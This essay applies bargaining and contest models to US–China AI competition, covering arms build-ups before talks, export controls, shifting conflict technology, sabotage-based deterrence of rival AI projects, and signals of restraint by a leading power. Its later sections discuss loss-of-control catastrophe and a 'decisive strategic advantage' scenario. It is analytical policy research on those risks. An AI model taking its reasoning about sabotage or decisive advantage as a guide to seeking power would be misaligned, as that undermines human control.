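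Two sides that expect to settle may still arm as heavily as if they expected to fight. Suppose a fight would preserve only 60 per cent of the prize, so that A expects 60p − eA from fighting, where p is its chance of winning. By the same four steps, each side would spend 60/4 = 15 on the fight. If they bargain instead and follow the Nash solution, each gets its fighting payoff plus half of the 40 that a fight would destroy. A's share is then 60p + 20. The extra 20 doesn't depend on effort, so A gains as much from another unit of effort as it would in a fight. Nash bargaining corresponds to g = 0.6 here, and each side again spends 15. Each side ends up with 35 if they settle and 15 if they fight. Because they spend the same on arms either way, the whole difference comes from the destruction they avoid.

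In the AI case, a race with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe also preserves 60 per cent of the prize on average, if a catastrophe leaves nothing. At a 10 per cent risk, Nash bargaining corresponds to g = 0.9 and each side's effort rises to 22.5. The build-up before talks is therefore largest when both sides think a race would be fairly safe. This calculation holds the risk fixed, but in practice more effort may also make the race more dangerous.

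Washington and Beijing have no established rule for dividing the benefits of AI. Skaperdas points out that g can also stand for the probability that strength will decide the split. If both sides put that probability at 60 per cent and otherwise expect equal shares, they behave as if g were 0.6. Uncertainty about the rule is enough to start a build-up, even if the talks eventually produce an equal split.

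### Norms against threats

Governments often condemn threats while arming themselves. In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) asked whether condemning threats might do some good. They compared three ways of dividing a contested resource when both sides arm first. Two of them use each side's "ideal payoff", the most it could get if its rival received just enough not to fight.

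- Splitting the surplus gives both sides equal gains over their disagreement payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice makes both sides fall equally far short of their ideal payoffs.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, named after two economists, moves both sides the same fraction of the way from their disagreement payoffs to their ideal payoffs.

Two identical rivals both do best under equal sacrifice and worst when they split the surplus. When they split the surplus, a side that arms gets the whole benefit of its stronger claim, while both sides bear the cost through a smaller surplus. Under equal sacrifice, arming lowers a side's own ideal payoff and helps it only indirectly, by lowering its rival's ideal payoff. Anbarci and colleagues could not rank the Nash solution analytically, but in simulations it behaved most like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

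The ranking of the three rules applies when the contested resource has diminishing returns. If the parties can transfer value to each other at a constant rate, as in the examples with a prize of 100, all three rules produce the same split and the same effort. An AI agreement with large cash transfers would be close to this case, so choosing a gentler formula would achieve little unless it also gave less weight to what each side could get by racing. The ranking also fails when the parties are very different or the stakes are low. The stakes in AI are high, but the two sides may differ greatly in chips and talent.

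A follow-up, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade between the rivals. If the gains from trade are large enough, the rivals can keep the peace without arming when they split the surplus or sacrifice equally, but they always arm to some extent under the Nash solution. If the gains are small, they arm under every rule. This is some reason to worry about export controls and the retaliation they provoke, since both reduce the two countries' gains from trade.

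A norm that ignored strength may be impossible to sustain, even though it would seem best. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, consider two sides that expect an equal split and so don't arm. Under the ratio formula, a side that then spends even a tiny amount on arms is certain to win a fight, because its rival has none. If a fight preserves 60 per cent of the prize, attacking brings almost 60 per cent and settling brings 50, so the norm collapses. It can survive only if fighting destroys at least half the prize.

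If a fight preserves a larger share φ, settlement needs a minimum weight on strength:

g ≥ 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ))

The minimum weight is about 0.02 if a fight preserves 60 per cent of the prize, 0.2 if it preserves 80 per cent, and 0.4 if it preserves 90 per cent. With a prize of 100, each side's effort is then about 0.5, 5 and 10 respectively. Deterrence therefore requires some build-up, and more of it when racing looks safer.

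The exact figures depend heavily on the ratio formula, in which a single unit of effort is certain to beat zero. No AI power would start from zero, because both countries have commercial AI industries that would keep running under an equal-split norm. A country that suddenly raced ahead would face a capable rival, so an equal split may be somewhat more stable in AI than these figures imply.

### How expecting talks can increase the build-up

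Under Nash bargaining, the two sides in Skaperdas's model spend as much on arms when they expect to settle as when they expect to fight. Chang and Luo, in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (2017), find that they spend more when they expect to settle. In their model, destruction grows with the amount of arms. A side that expects to fight limits its arms because they will destroy part of what it hopes to win. It has less reason to do so when it expects to settle, because the fight never happens and the two sides share the value of the destruction they avoid.

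A simplified version with a fixed prize shows that this can even make fighting the better choice. Let the prize be 100, and let destruction grow with the cube of total effort, so that efforts of 20 each would destroy 5. Two sides that expect to fight then choose exactly 20, and each expects 27.5. Two sides that expect to settle choose about 23.1 and get 26.9. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Fighting is the better choice only because Chang and Luo's parties decide whether to fight at the same time as they decide how much to arm. If they moved in Skaperdas's order, they would arm first and then see that settling saves the 5. They would not choose war in this example, although they could still spend more on arms than they would have in a war.

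Chang and Luo also describe a laboratory experiment by Smith and colleagues (2014), who varied the cost of weapons and whether having more of them made fighting more destructive. Participants fought least when weapons were cheap and destruction grew with the number of weapons, and most when weapons were cheap and destruction stayed the same. People seem to respond to the prospect of a more destructive fight, though the experiment tests whether they choose to fight rather than how much they arm.

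For AI, the mechanism depends on what a deal covers. A peace settlement removes most of the danger from weapons, because weapons in storage destroy little. A deal that only divides the benefits of AI, however, would leave both sides training the same systems, and the training itself may be hazardous. Both sides would still be at risk of a disaster, though fear of one would also still restrain them.

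In *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) distinguish what parties build in advance from what they spend only if they fight. In AI, data centres and trained staff would be the advance investment, and the electricity and labour for a final push would be the later expense.

Suppose the prize is 100 and A's effort counts three times as much as B's. With advance investment and later spending priced equally, and advance investment moderately productive (an exponent of 0.5), Schaller and Skaperdas's formulas give the following illustration:

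| | A's and B's advance investment | A's share or chance of winning | Expected gains (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect to settle | 9.4 and 9.4 | 75% | 65.6, 15.6 |
| Both expect to fight | 8.1 and 0.9 | 90% | 72.9, 0.1 |

B invests very little if it expects a fight, because it would probably lose. If it expects talks, it invests ten times as much, because each unit it invests improves its share. A would therefore rather commit to a fight, although the two sides together do better by settling. A has to make that commitment before they invest, because afterwards both would prefer to settle.

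The leader in AI could likewise object that opening talks would give the laggard a reason to catch up. Experiments only weakly support the link between unequal strength and conflict. According to Schaller and Skaperdas, one study found that greater inequality did not produce more conflict, another found a smaller increase than expected, and a third found an increase only when participants negotiated the split themselves. None of these experiments included the advance investment that the argument depends on.

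### What kind of investment it is

A side's incentive to invest before talks depends on what the investment does. Some investments, like arms, improve the side's own fallback. Others make racing less dangerous for both sides, raise the value of a deal, or make a limit easier to obey.

| Investment | Main effect on the bargain | Likely amount, compared with what is best for the parties together |
|---|---|---|
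| Capability | Improves one side's disagreement payoff at the other's expense | Too much |
| Shared safety research | Improves both disagreement payoffs | Too little |
| Verification tools | Raise the value of a deal | Too little |
| Cheaper compliance | Makes it easier to ask one side for more restraint | Too little |

Skaperdas's model applies to investment in AI capability. Each side builds because the other does, and equal efforts leave the split unchanged. The prediction that both sides will overinvest is less certain for AI than for arms, since a capable AI system also has civilian uses. It is most convincing for effort that mainly serves to stay ahead, such as rushing to finish a system a few months before a rival.

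When the results of safety research spread, the problem is instead too little investment. In the earlier example with a 40 per cent catastrophe risk, research that halves the risk raises A's disagreement payoff from 36 to 48 and B's from 24 to 32. The research is worth 20 to them together, but if it costs 15, neither will pay for it alone, because A would gain only 12 and B only 8.

If A and B are sure to sign a deal that removes the risk anyway, the research affects only the split, raising A's share from 56 to 58 and lowering B's from 44 to 42. A laggard that expects an agreement could therefore lose from research that would help it in a race.

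The research can also make the two sides less willing to sign. Suppose again that the deal uses up 15 and leaves 85 to share. If research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 10 per cent, the two sides' combined expected payoff from a race rises from 60 to 90. This is more than the 85 they would share under the deal, so they no longer sign. Their choice is right by their own accounting, but it leaves out other countries, which would suffer in a catastrophe and have no seat at the talks. For those countries, a race with a 10 per cent risk may be worse than the agreement it replaced.

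This is a poor argument for withholding safety research, because it assumes that the talks would have produced an agreement without the research. If the talks fail for some other reason, the research still reduces the risk. Companies also do some of this work because customers want reliable models, so the shortfall should be greatest in research that protects everyone without improving a product.

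Verification tools, such as devices that check how a data centre uses its chips, do little for a party that intends to race. If a tool reduces the cost of a deal from 15 to 5, the surplus grows by 10, and each side gets 5 regardless of who built the tool. The builder has already spent its money by the time they bargain, so it cannot demand repayment. If the tool costs 7 to build, neither side builds it alone, although doing so would give them a combined net gain of 3. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which a party invests too little because others will capture part of the return. Agreeing to share the cost before anyone builds the tool would solve it.

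### Lessons from climate treaties

Economists have studied hold-up in climate negotiations, where countries also invest for years before they agree on limits. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that choose their own policies in a first period and negotiate over pollution in a second. A region that neglects clean technology early finds it harder to cut pollution later.

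A small example shows how much investment can be lost when a treaty comes late. Suppose two identical regions each suffer damage of 10 from every dirty plant still running in either region, and that converting x plants in one period costs a region x²/2. With a treaty from the start, each region would convert 20 plants per period, or 40 over two periods. Without any treaty, each would convert 10 per period, or 20 in total. If they expect a treaty in the second period, each converts 10 plants in the first period and 20 in the second, or 30 in total. The expected treaty does not increase early investment because an early conversion is worth 20 to the two regions together, but only 10 to the region that pays for it.

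Early investment can fall further, for strategic reasons. Beccherle and Tirole identify three:

- Brinkmanship: a region with lax policies would pollute more if talks failed. That worsens the other region's fallback, so it will concede more.
- Effort substitution: a region prepares partly for the failure of the talks. In that event it would cut little, so it needs little clean technology.
- Raising a rival's cost: if each extra tonne does more damage than the last, a region that commits itself to pollute gives others a reason to cut.

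Delaying a treaty leads to more pollution later than signing one immediately. In some cases it leads to more pollution than having no negotiations at all, even after counting the treaty's cuts.

The closest AI parallel to a lax early policy may be a legal or commercial right that outlasts the talks. Beccherle and Tirole apply their model to pollution allowances that governments issue now for use later. The holders become a lobby that any later treaty must satisfy. Long-term operating permits or subsidies for data centres could do the same for AI by making a future cap more expensive to impose. A government might grant them for ordinary commercial reasons and still gain a stronger excuse to refuse a limit.

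Low compliance costs can be a disadvantage for a related reason. Konrad's working paper *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, which Buchholz and Konrad (1994) developed into an article of the same name, shows that a country may choose a technology that makes cutting emissions expensive, even when one that makes it cheaper is available at the same price. This convinces other countries that it won't cut much. If nobody cooperates, the others cut more themselves, and if the countries negotiate, the one that chose the technology starts from a better disagreement point.

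A state that would lose little by pausing AI projects might likewise face demands to pause more of them. It would gain from appearing dependent on uninterrupted development, and might hesitate to design data centres that are easy to inspect or switch off. This incentive is weaker if the deal compensates each side for its losses, since other states could then buy restraint cheaply from a state that loses little by pausing.

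The comparison with climate fails because other countries may respond differently to an uncooperative AI power. Konrad's uncooperative country gets others to do its work: when it commits itself to pollute, they have reason to pollute less, because somebody must limit the damage. In an AI race, others may have reason to go faster, because falling behind is dangerous, so an uncooperative power could provoke the race it hoped to avoid. That should make deliberate unreadiness less attractive in AI if the talks seem likely to fail.

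The economist Bård Harstad has studied what happens when climate agreements come up for renewal. A country that has invested in clean technology can cut emissions cheaply, so others press it to make more of the next round of cuts. Countries foresee this and invest less as the negotiations approach. Beccherle and Tirole note Harstad's finding that, under some conditions, short agreements lead to more pollution than no agreement.

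In an article from the University of Oslo, Harstad recommends commitments that don't expire but that the parties renegotiate often, as they do with trade agreements. If a renegotiation fails, the old limit stays in force, and a country that has invested in clean technology can meet it easily, so the investment leaves it better off in that case. When an agreement expires, a country has no existing limit that its technology would help it meet, and the technology mostly benefits others. Where a short agreement is unavoidable, he finds that it should be more ambitious, to restore some of the incentive to invest.

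An AI agreement could use the same structure, with a permanent cap and regular reviews, which would make it worthwhile to develop cheaper ways to comply. In climate policy, a technology that makes a cap easier to meet also reduces pollution. But the easiest way to comply with a cap on computing power is to find more efficient algorithms, which could let a developer build a dangerous model within the cap. Harstad's solution therefore works for AI only if the limit is based on how dangerous models are, rather than on a single input such as computing power.

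### Are data centres and export controls bargaining moves?

Spending on computing power fits the pattern of a build-up before negotiations, but a company that expects to profit from a data centre would build it with or without negotiations.

The two motives can work together. Suppose that every unit of effort earns back a fraction r of its cost from customers. The net price of effort falls to 1 − r, and Skaperdas's formula becomes

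e = gT / (4(1 − r))

With T = 100 and g = 0.6, each side spends 15 if the spending brings in no revenue. If customers cover 80 per cent of the cost, each side spends 75 and recovers 60, so the net cost is still 15 but the build-up is five times as large. If danger grows with the amount of computing power, a technology's commercial usefulness can make a modest strategic motive much more dangerous.

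The same formula shows why observers can infer little about the motive from the size of the spending. As r approaches 1, commercial returns cover nearly all the spending, and the strategic part becomes hard to detect. If r is above 1, companies would expand for profit alone until returns fell. A bargaining motive would explain only the spending beyond that point, and outsiders rarely know what return a company expects on its last data centre.

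Commercial motives are the simpler explanation for most company spending in 2026. American companies were building data centres well before the two governments opened their AI dialogue in September. The companies pay for the investment and keep the revenue, but they would not receive the share that a stronger position might win for their country in a treaty. They may also fear falling behind domestic competitors, a rivalry that a bargain between two states leaves out.

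State support would be better evidence of a bargaining motive, especially if it paid for capacity that no customer wanted or grew as negotiations approached. Even then, a government might be preparing to win the race rather than to negotiate. Both aims call for much the same investment, which is the main reason it is hard to infer intentions from a build-up.

Export controls are harder to explain commercially, since they cost American chipmakers sales. They also work differently from building more at home, by making effort more expensive for China. Suppose, as an illustration, that controls double B's cost per unit of effort, again with a prize of 100 and g = 0.6:

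| | A's effort | B's effort | A's share | Gains (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 15 | 15 | 50 | 35, 35 |
| B pays twice as much per unit | 13.3 | 6.7 | 60 | 46.7, 26.7 |

A would accept up to 11.7 in lost chip sales to impose these controls. The controls shift the split and also reduce waste slightly, since the two sides spend 26.7 in total instead of 30. This assumes that B cannot get around the controls. If they lead B to make its own chips at the old price, A loses its advantage and still loses the sales.

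The new chip restrictions that Washington imposed in the week of the Shenzhen meeting are consistent with this account but do not prove it. They could be brinkmanship, or they could be an attempt to slow military uses of AI in China, which Washington would have reason to do even if it expected no agreement.

American officials have kept the chip controls off the agenda, which is evidence that they aren't holding the controls in reserve as a concession. But if the controls worsen what China can expect from a race, they weaken its position in any talks about AI, even if the two sides never discuss chips. China may reasonably respond to that effect whatever the American motive, and it has little reason to believe assurances that the controls are unrelated to the negotiations.

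### Rules that blunt the incentive

An agreement could discourage a build-up by basing each side's quota on its computing power at a date before the talks began, so that later construction would not raise the quota. In a related proposal for climate policy, Beccherle and Tirole suggest that if an ambitious treaty is out of reach, countries should at least limit the allowances they issue for future use.

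An early baseline date favours whoever was ahead at the time, so a laggard that is catching up has good reason to reject it. If the parties know the date in advance, they will build faster before it arrives. In the first row of the table on export controls, a baseline would have to hold even though each side knows it could still spend 15 and reopen the deal from a stronger position.

If both sides believe in an equal-split norm, it removes all reward for effort. But a leader that expects 54 from a race, as in the earlier example with a 10 per cent risk, will not accept 50. At a 40 per cent risk it expects only 36, and an equal split becomes attractive, so the norm is easiest to adopt when both sides think a race is very risky. The norm also gives the stronger side in Schaller and Skaperdas's model another reason to avoid talks.

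The parties could instead guarantee part of the prize in advance and bargain only over the rest. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, guaranteeing half the prize halves each side's effort. With a prize of 100 and g = 0.6, each side would spend 7.5 instead of 15 and end up with 42.5 instead of 35. Each country might promise the other lasting access to medical AI models or a fixed share of certain AI revenues. Such promises would be hardest to keep in the areas that matter most for power, because the leader would have the most to gain there by withdrawing access later.

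Finally, an agreement could ignore late build-up or require the parties to shut it down. A clause might exclude data centres finished after the talks began from quota calculations and place them under joint inspection. But their owner could still use them if the agreement collapsed, so they would continue to improve its disagreement payoff. Excluding them works only if the owner would need a long time to bring them back into use, or if the parties dismantle them.

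## When the technology of conflict changes during the talks

The calculations so far assume that both sides know how effort affects the chance of winning, and that this relationship, called the conflict technology, stays the same from the start of the talks until the end of the deal. This may be roughly true for tanks and artillery. But AI developers put much of their effort into changing how much a given amount of effort can achieve, so a formula that is accurate at signing may soon be wrong.

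### How much a small lead is worth

In the general version of the ratio formula, both efforts carry an exponent m, the decisiveness of the contest:

p = eA^m / (eA^m + eB^m)

Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite a derivation by Jia (2005) in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. A higher m means luck matters less, so a side with a small lead in effort wins more often.

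Decisiveness also affects how much the two sides spend. Under Skaperdas's division rule, in which relative effort decides a fraction g of the split, the same steps as before now give each side an effort of

e = gmT/4

For a prize of 100 and g = 0.6, this gives:

| Decisiveness (m) | A's chance with 20% more effort than B | Equilibrium effort of each side | Gain of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52.3% | 7.5 | 42.5 |
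| 1 | 54.5% | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 59% | 30 | 20 |
| 10 | 86% | no stable level | – |

At m = 2 the two sides together spend 60, which is all of the prize that strength decides. Above 2 the formula no longer works, because each side would do better to spend nothing than to make the effort it gives. But if one side spends nothing, the other needs only a small effort to win, which gives the first side a reason to spend again. No pair of efforts is stable, so neither side can predict what the other will build. A rise in decisiveness can therefore hurt both sides without favouring either.

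Hirshleifer asked in 1995 when rivals who keep contesting each other's resources can coexist. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) summarises his result that, if decisiveness (m) is high enough, the only stable outcomes leave one player with everything. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose each side wins a share p of the prize and puts the same fraction of it into the next round. The ratio of their efforts in the next round is then the current ratio raised to the power m. If A and B start at 60 to 40 and m is 0.5, A's share falls to 55 per cent after one round and 53 after two. If m is 2, A's share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent. In this version, A's lead shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1.

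Fearon reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which states bargain over territory that itself provides military strength. When decisiveness is low, meaning that extra territory changes the odds of winning a war only a little, almost any starting division leads through a series of concessions to a rough balance. When it is high, the larger state can gradually absorb the smaller one without a war. The closest counterpart in AI is the revenue and computing power used to build the next model. A deal that shares these according to current strength could preserve a balance if decisiveness is low, but slowly destroy it if decisiveness is high.

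A ratio may not be the right formula. In the main alternative, which Roussel and colleagues used in their model of racing and pausing, the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' efforts. The choice of formula matters for any cap, because a proportional cut preserves the leader's advantage under the ratio formula but erodes it under the difference formula. Suppose efforts of 30 and 20 give A a 62 per cent chance under a difference formula. If both sides halve their efforts, the gap shrinks from 10 to 5 and A's chance falls to 56 per cent.

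### How AI development changes the formula

Algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability from the same computing power. One can model each side's effective effort as its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If both sides improve at the same rate, the odds stay the same, but a fixed cap allows increasingly capable systems. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. By the end of a two-year cap, each side could have systems that would have needed four times the permitted computing power at signing. If the halving takes six months, the factor is 16, and if it takes two years, the factor is 2. These rates are illustrative, but negotiators who fix a cap for several years are betting on some such rate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the trend in computing requirements among the questions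 researchers need to answer before a halt could work. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

If only one side finds a better algorithm, the odds move as well. With equal computing power, a doubling of B's efficiency raises its chance from 50 to 67 per cent at m = 1, and to 80 per cent at m = 2. An inspector who counts chips would see no change. (Uncertainty about who is ahead creates problems of its own.)

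The ratio formula also assumes that A's effort helps only A, but AI developers learn from each other. Suppose A's effort is 60 and B's is 40, and B can use a quarter of what A discovers. B's effective effort is then 55, and A's chance of winning falls from 60 to 52 per cent. If A expands to 80, its chance rises to 57 per cent, compared with 67 per cent if B learned nothing from A. This learning narrows the gap between developers and reduces the reward for getting ahead.

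Barnett and Scher expect the present course of AI development to include the open release of highly capable models, which would spread them far beyond their makers. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite the possibility that a small initial lead in building more capable AI could compound into a much larger one. In China, Alibaba trains on its own chips, but export controls have reportedly slowed some models, so the news from there doesn't settle how fast the gap in capability is changing.

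Decisiveness may increase suddenly. A 20 per cent lead could matter little for years and then become overwhelming if it lets one side reach a particular capability first, such as AI that can disable an opponent's defences. In the formula, this would be like m rising from 1 to 10 during the life of a treaty. The extreme case is a "decisive strategic advantage", which Patell and Guest define as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

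Experts disagree about whether such a threshold exists. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence. Patell and Guest think this is far from clear, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They cite a forthcoming paper in which Coates considers this unlikely. But they add that a government may act on the fear of a threshold even if none exists. They also cite research on Chinese military analysts who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

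Finally, effort can produce a system that nobody controls. In the formulas above, one side always wins, so the two sides' chances add up to one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a variant that allows a draw by adding 1 to the denominator. This variant doesn't describe loss of control, because a draw becomes less likely as the two sides put in more effort, while a disaster probably becomes more likely.

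A better description multiplies each side's chance of winning by the probability that the race ends safely. Suppose every unit of effort by either side adds half a percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing. For a prize of 100, this risk has the same effect as a 50 per cent tax on effort. Both sides still race, but each puts in 16.7 units of effort instead of 25. A and B each have about a 42 per cent chance of winning, and there is a 17 per cent chance that nobody wins.

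Estimates of that remainder differ. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, which implies a much higher figure than the one Roussel and colleagues took from surveys. Part of the gap exists because a general forecast also covers futures in which nobody builds superintelligence.

### When attack wears down defence

So far the technology has changed because of discoveries or spillovers. It can also change because one side aims its effort at whatever the other has built. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this for cybersecurity, with an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI. The chance of a successful breach is

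q = q0·h(a) / [q0·h(a) + (1 − q0)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here q0 is the chance of a breach without AI, a is the attacker's investment in AI, d is the defender's, and s measures how well the defender's investment works. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, through h(a), which rises with a. It also makes each unit of defence less effective, through δ(a), which falls with a.

To see how much the second effect matters, suppose the chance of a breach without AI is 20 per cent. The attacker's AI doubles the strength of its attacks and cuts the value of each unit of defence to a quarter. With d = 4, s = 1 and δ starting at 1, the formula gives:

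| Who uses AI | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 20% |
| Only the defender | 5% |
| Only the attacker | 33% |
| Both, if the attacker's AI did not weaken the defence | 9% |
| Both, with the weakening | 20% |

In this illustration, the defender has invested heavily but faces the same risk as at the start. Doubling the investment again would reduce that risk to 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the defence had remained as effective.

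Bono calls the loss in value the adversarial discount. It grows with the attacker's investment, and the attacker has more reason to invest when there is more defence to undermine. His "arms race ratio" compares the effect of one more unit of attack with that of one more unit of defence. The ratio rises as the defender invests, so a defender that starts with the advantage can lose it by investing more. In his model, the race still settles at a single steady level as long as defences don't lose their value too quickly.

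Bono's remedy is to share information. If a defender can use what it learns from an attack on one system to protect all its others, the attacker gains nothing from having many systems to choose from. If it can't, defence may become useless as the number of systems grows. But detecting a whole campaign requires data from many organisations, and each would prefer the others to provide it.

This is a theoretical model of hackers and their targets, without data, and Bono doesn't apply it to treaties. But it is relevant to any agreement that relies on secrecy or security to maintain a balance. A leader may accept limits because it believes its rival can't steal its models. If the rival's AI gets better at breaking in, the leader's protection loses value, even though the leader has kept its promises and hasn't reduced that protection.

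### Why the terms of a deal go stale

In the first example, efforts of 30 and 20 gave A a 60 per cent chance of winning, and both sides accepted any split that left A with between 52 and 72. Suppose they settle on 60.

If B's algorithms then become 25 per cent more efficient, A's chance falls to about 55 per cent and the bargaining range moves to between 45 and 65. The old split still lies inside that range, so B may object but has no reason to walk out. If B's efficiency doubles instead, A's chance falls to 43 per cent and the range runs from about 31 to 51. B would then rather fight than leave A with 60. It would even reject giving A 52, the lowest share A would have accepted at signing. B would therefore reject every division that both sides would have accepted before the breakthrough.

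A deal can survive larger changes in the technology of conflict when the bargaining range is wider. It lasts longer if both sides would lose a lot by fighting, which widens the range, and if they choose a split well inside the range.

The parties could also agree to revise the terms whenever their relative strength changes. That would keep the deal acceptable at every later date, but a declining side would expect its share to shrink, so it may prefer to fight while it is still strong.

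### The power-shift problem

This is the commitment problem that Fearon described in 1995 and the political scientist Robert Powell later developed. It can arise even when neither side makes mistakes and both know exactly how strong the other is now and will be later.

Suppose A and B share 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. Either side can start a war in either period. A war costs each side 10 once, and the winner keeps everything from then on. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, so it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from fighting today, and B expects 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50.

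If they keep the peace today, B can threaten war tomorrow. Let q be B's chance of winning by then. B will accept nothing less than 100q − 10 tomorrow, because it could get that by fighting. The best that peace can offer A is therefore all of today's 100, plus whatever is left tomorrow:

100 + 100 − (100q − 10) = 210 − 100q

| B's chance of winning tomorrow | Least B accepts tomorrow | Most A can get from peace | A's payoff from war today | Outcome |
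|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 150 | 130 | Peace is possible |
| 80% | 70 | 130 | 130 | On the edge |
| 90% | 80 | 120 | 130 | War |

In the last row, both sides would prefer a deal that gave A 130 and B 70 to war. War gives B only 50, so B would promise to accept 70 tomorrow. But A knows that tomorrow B will be strong enough to insist on 80.

B's chance has to rise from 30 to more than 80 per cent before peace fails here, which is a very large shift. Much smaller ones are enough if the future is longer. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, prove this for two sides that contest the same resource in every period, where the loser of a war is out for good. They can make deals for one period at a time but can't bind themselves beyond it. Let δ be the weight of each period relative to the one before, and let B's chance of winning rise from p to p′. No sequence of such deals can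 keep the peace if

(δp′ − p) / (1 − δ) > cA + δcB

where cA and cB are the costs of war, measured in periods' worth of the resource. Suppose war costs each side a full year's worth. If δ is 0.9, a rise in B's chance from 30 to 60 per cent is enough for war, since the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 1.9. A rise to 50 per cent is not enough by this test. If δ is 0.95, it is. Patience makes the problem worse, as it does in the models of lasting victory.

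In AI, it is not obvious which side is in decline and so has a motive to strike first. The answer depends on whether gaps in AI close or widen, which is disputed. If rivals learn quickly from the leader, the United States' lead will shrink, and it has a reason to press its advantage while it lasts. If leads compound, China's position will only get worse, and China has a reason to act early.

### Sabotage instead of war

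A state that fears a rival's progress could attack the rival's AI programme without starting a full war, by hacking into it or destroying data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a theory of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this possibility. Barnett and Scher analyse a similar scenario, in which countries' threats to sabotage each other's AI projects keep development slow. Attacks may occur, but the threat alone could be enough.

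The reasoning follows from the power-shift problem. Suppose B would lose 100 if A gained and exploited a decisive advantage. If B would lose 20 in a war to prevent this, it should fight once it puts the chance of that outcome above 20 per cent. If B would lose only 5 through sabotage, and sabotage always works, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 10 per cent. Smaller losses from sabotage make B's threat more believable, which helps deterrence, but they also mean that a fairly mild suspicion could set off an attack, and A might retaliate.

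Some means of sabotage may already be in place. Patell and Guest mention Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation. US security agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure.

Barnett and Scher credit the scheme with slowing AI development and requiring little cooperation. But they argue that it stays stable only if countries can see into each other's projects and disrupt them. Both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. Better algorithms could change that by letting a state build a dangerous system in a smaller facility that is easier to hide. With less warning, rivals would also have less time to respond. Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, yet weak enough for a rival state to get in. Barnett and Scher rate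 the scenario's risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as moderate. They would like it to lead to an agreement with verification.

Other critics doubt that states would attack at all. Of the writers Patell and Guest survey, Hendrycks and his co-authors consider preventive conflict most likely, while Burdette and colleagues, in a 2025 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, consider it least likely. If the sceptics are right, the threat of sabotage will not restrain a determined leader, but a war over AI is also less likely.

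Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the strategy later in 2025, in *AI deterrence is our best option*. They argue partly that states can't trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building such trust. If the leading state could make its restraint credible, its rivals would have less reason for sabotage.

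### When a leader's promise is believed

Patell and Guest, who work at the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They don't claim that this is the best strategy, only that it deserves comparison with the others. They study it with four games that share the same order of moves:

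1. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The leader sends a costly signal of restraint.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

An aggressive leader gains a great deal from exploiting its advantage, while a restrained leader gains nothing. The games differ only in when the leader bears the loss from sending its signal.

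| Type of signal | When the leader pays | Does it make restraint credible? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it holds back | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

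If an aggressive leader would gain 80 from exploiting its advantage and a preventive war would cost each side 20, a sunk cost of 15 doesn't help the rival tell whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. A restrained leader would incur it to avoid the war, and so would an aggressive one, which would still expect to come out 65 ahead. The sunk cost would have to exceed 100 to deter the aggressive leader, but a restrained leader would accept the war rather than incur more than 20. The aggressive leader has more to gain from delay, so it will always be willing to incur a larger sunk cost than the restrained one.

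Tying hands, by contrast, restrains even an aggressive leader, provided it would lose 80 or more by exploiting its advantage. The rival still doesn't know which type of leader it faces, but it no longer needs to. In the basic games, the rival believes a promise only because breaking it would leave the leader worse off, never because the promise reveals good intentions.

There is one exception. An aggressive leader may refuse to bind itself with a promise if it fears that an unused advantage will slip away and would prefer even an early war to losing it. A leader that agrees to the promise then shows that it is restrained. This requires the penalty for breaking the promise to exceed the aggressive leader's gain by at least the loss from the war, which is 100 in the example.

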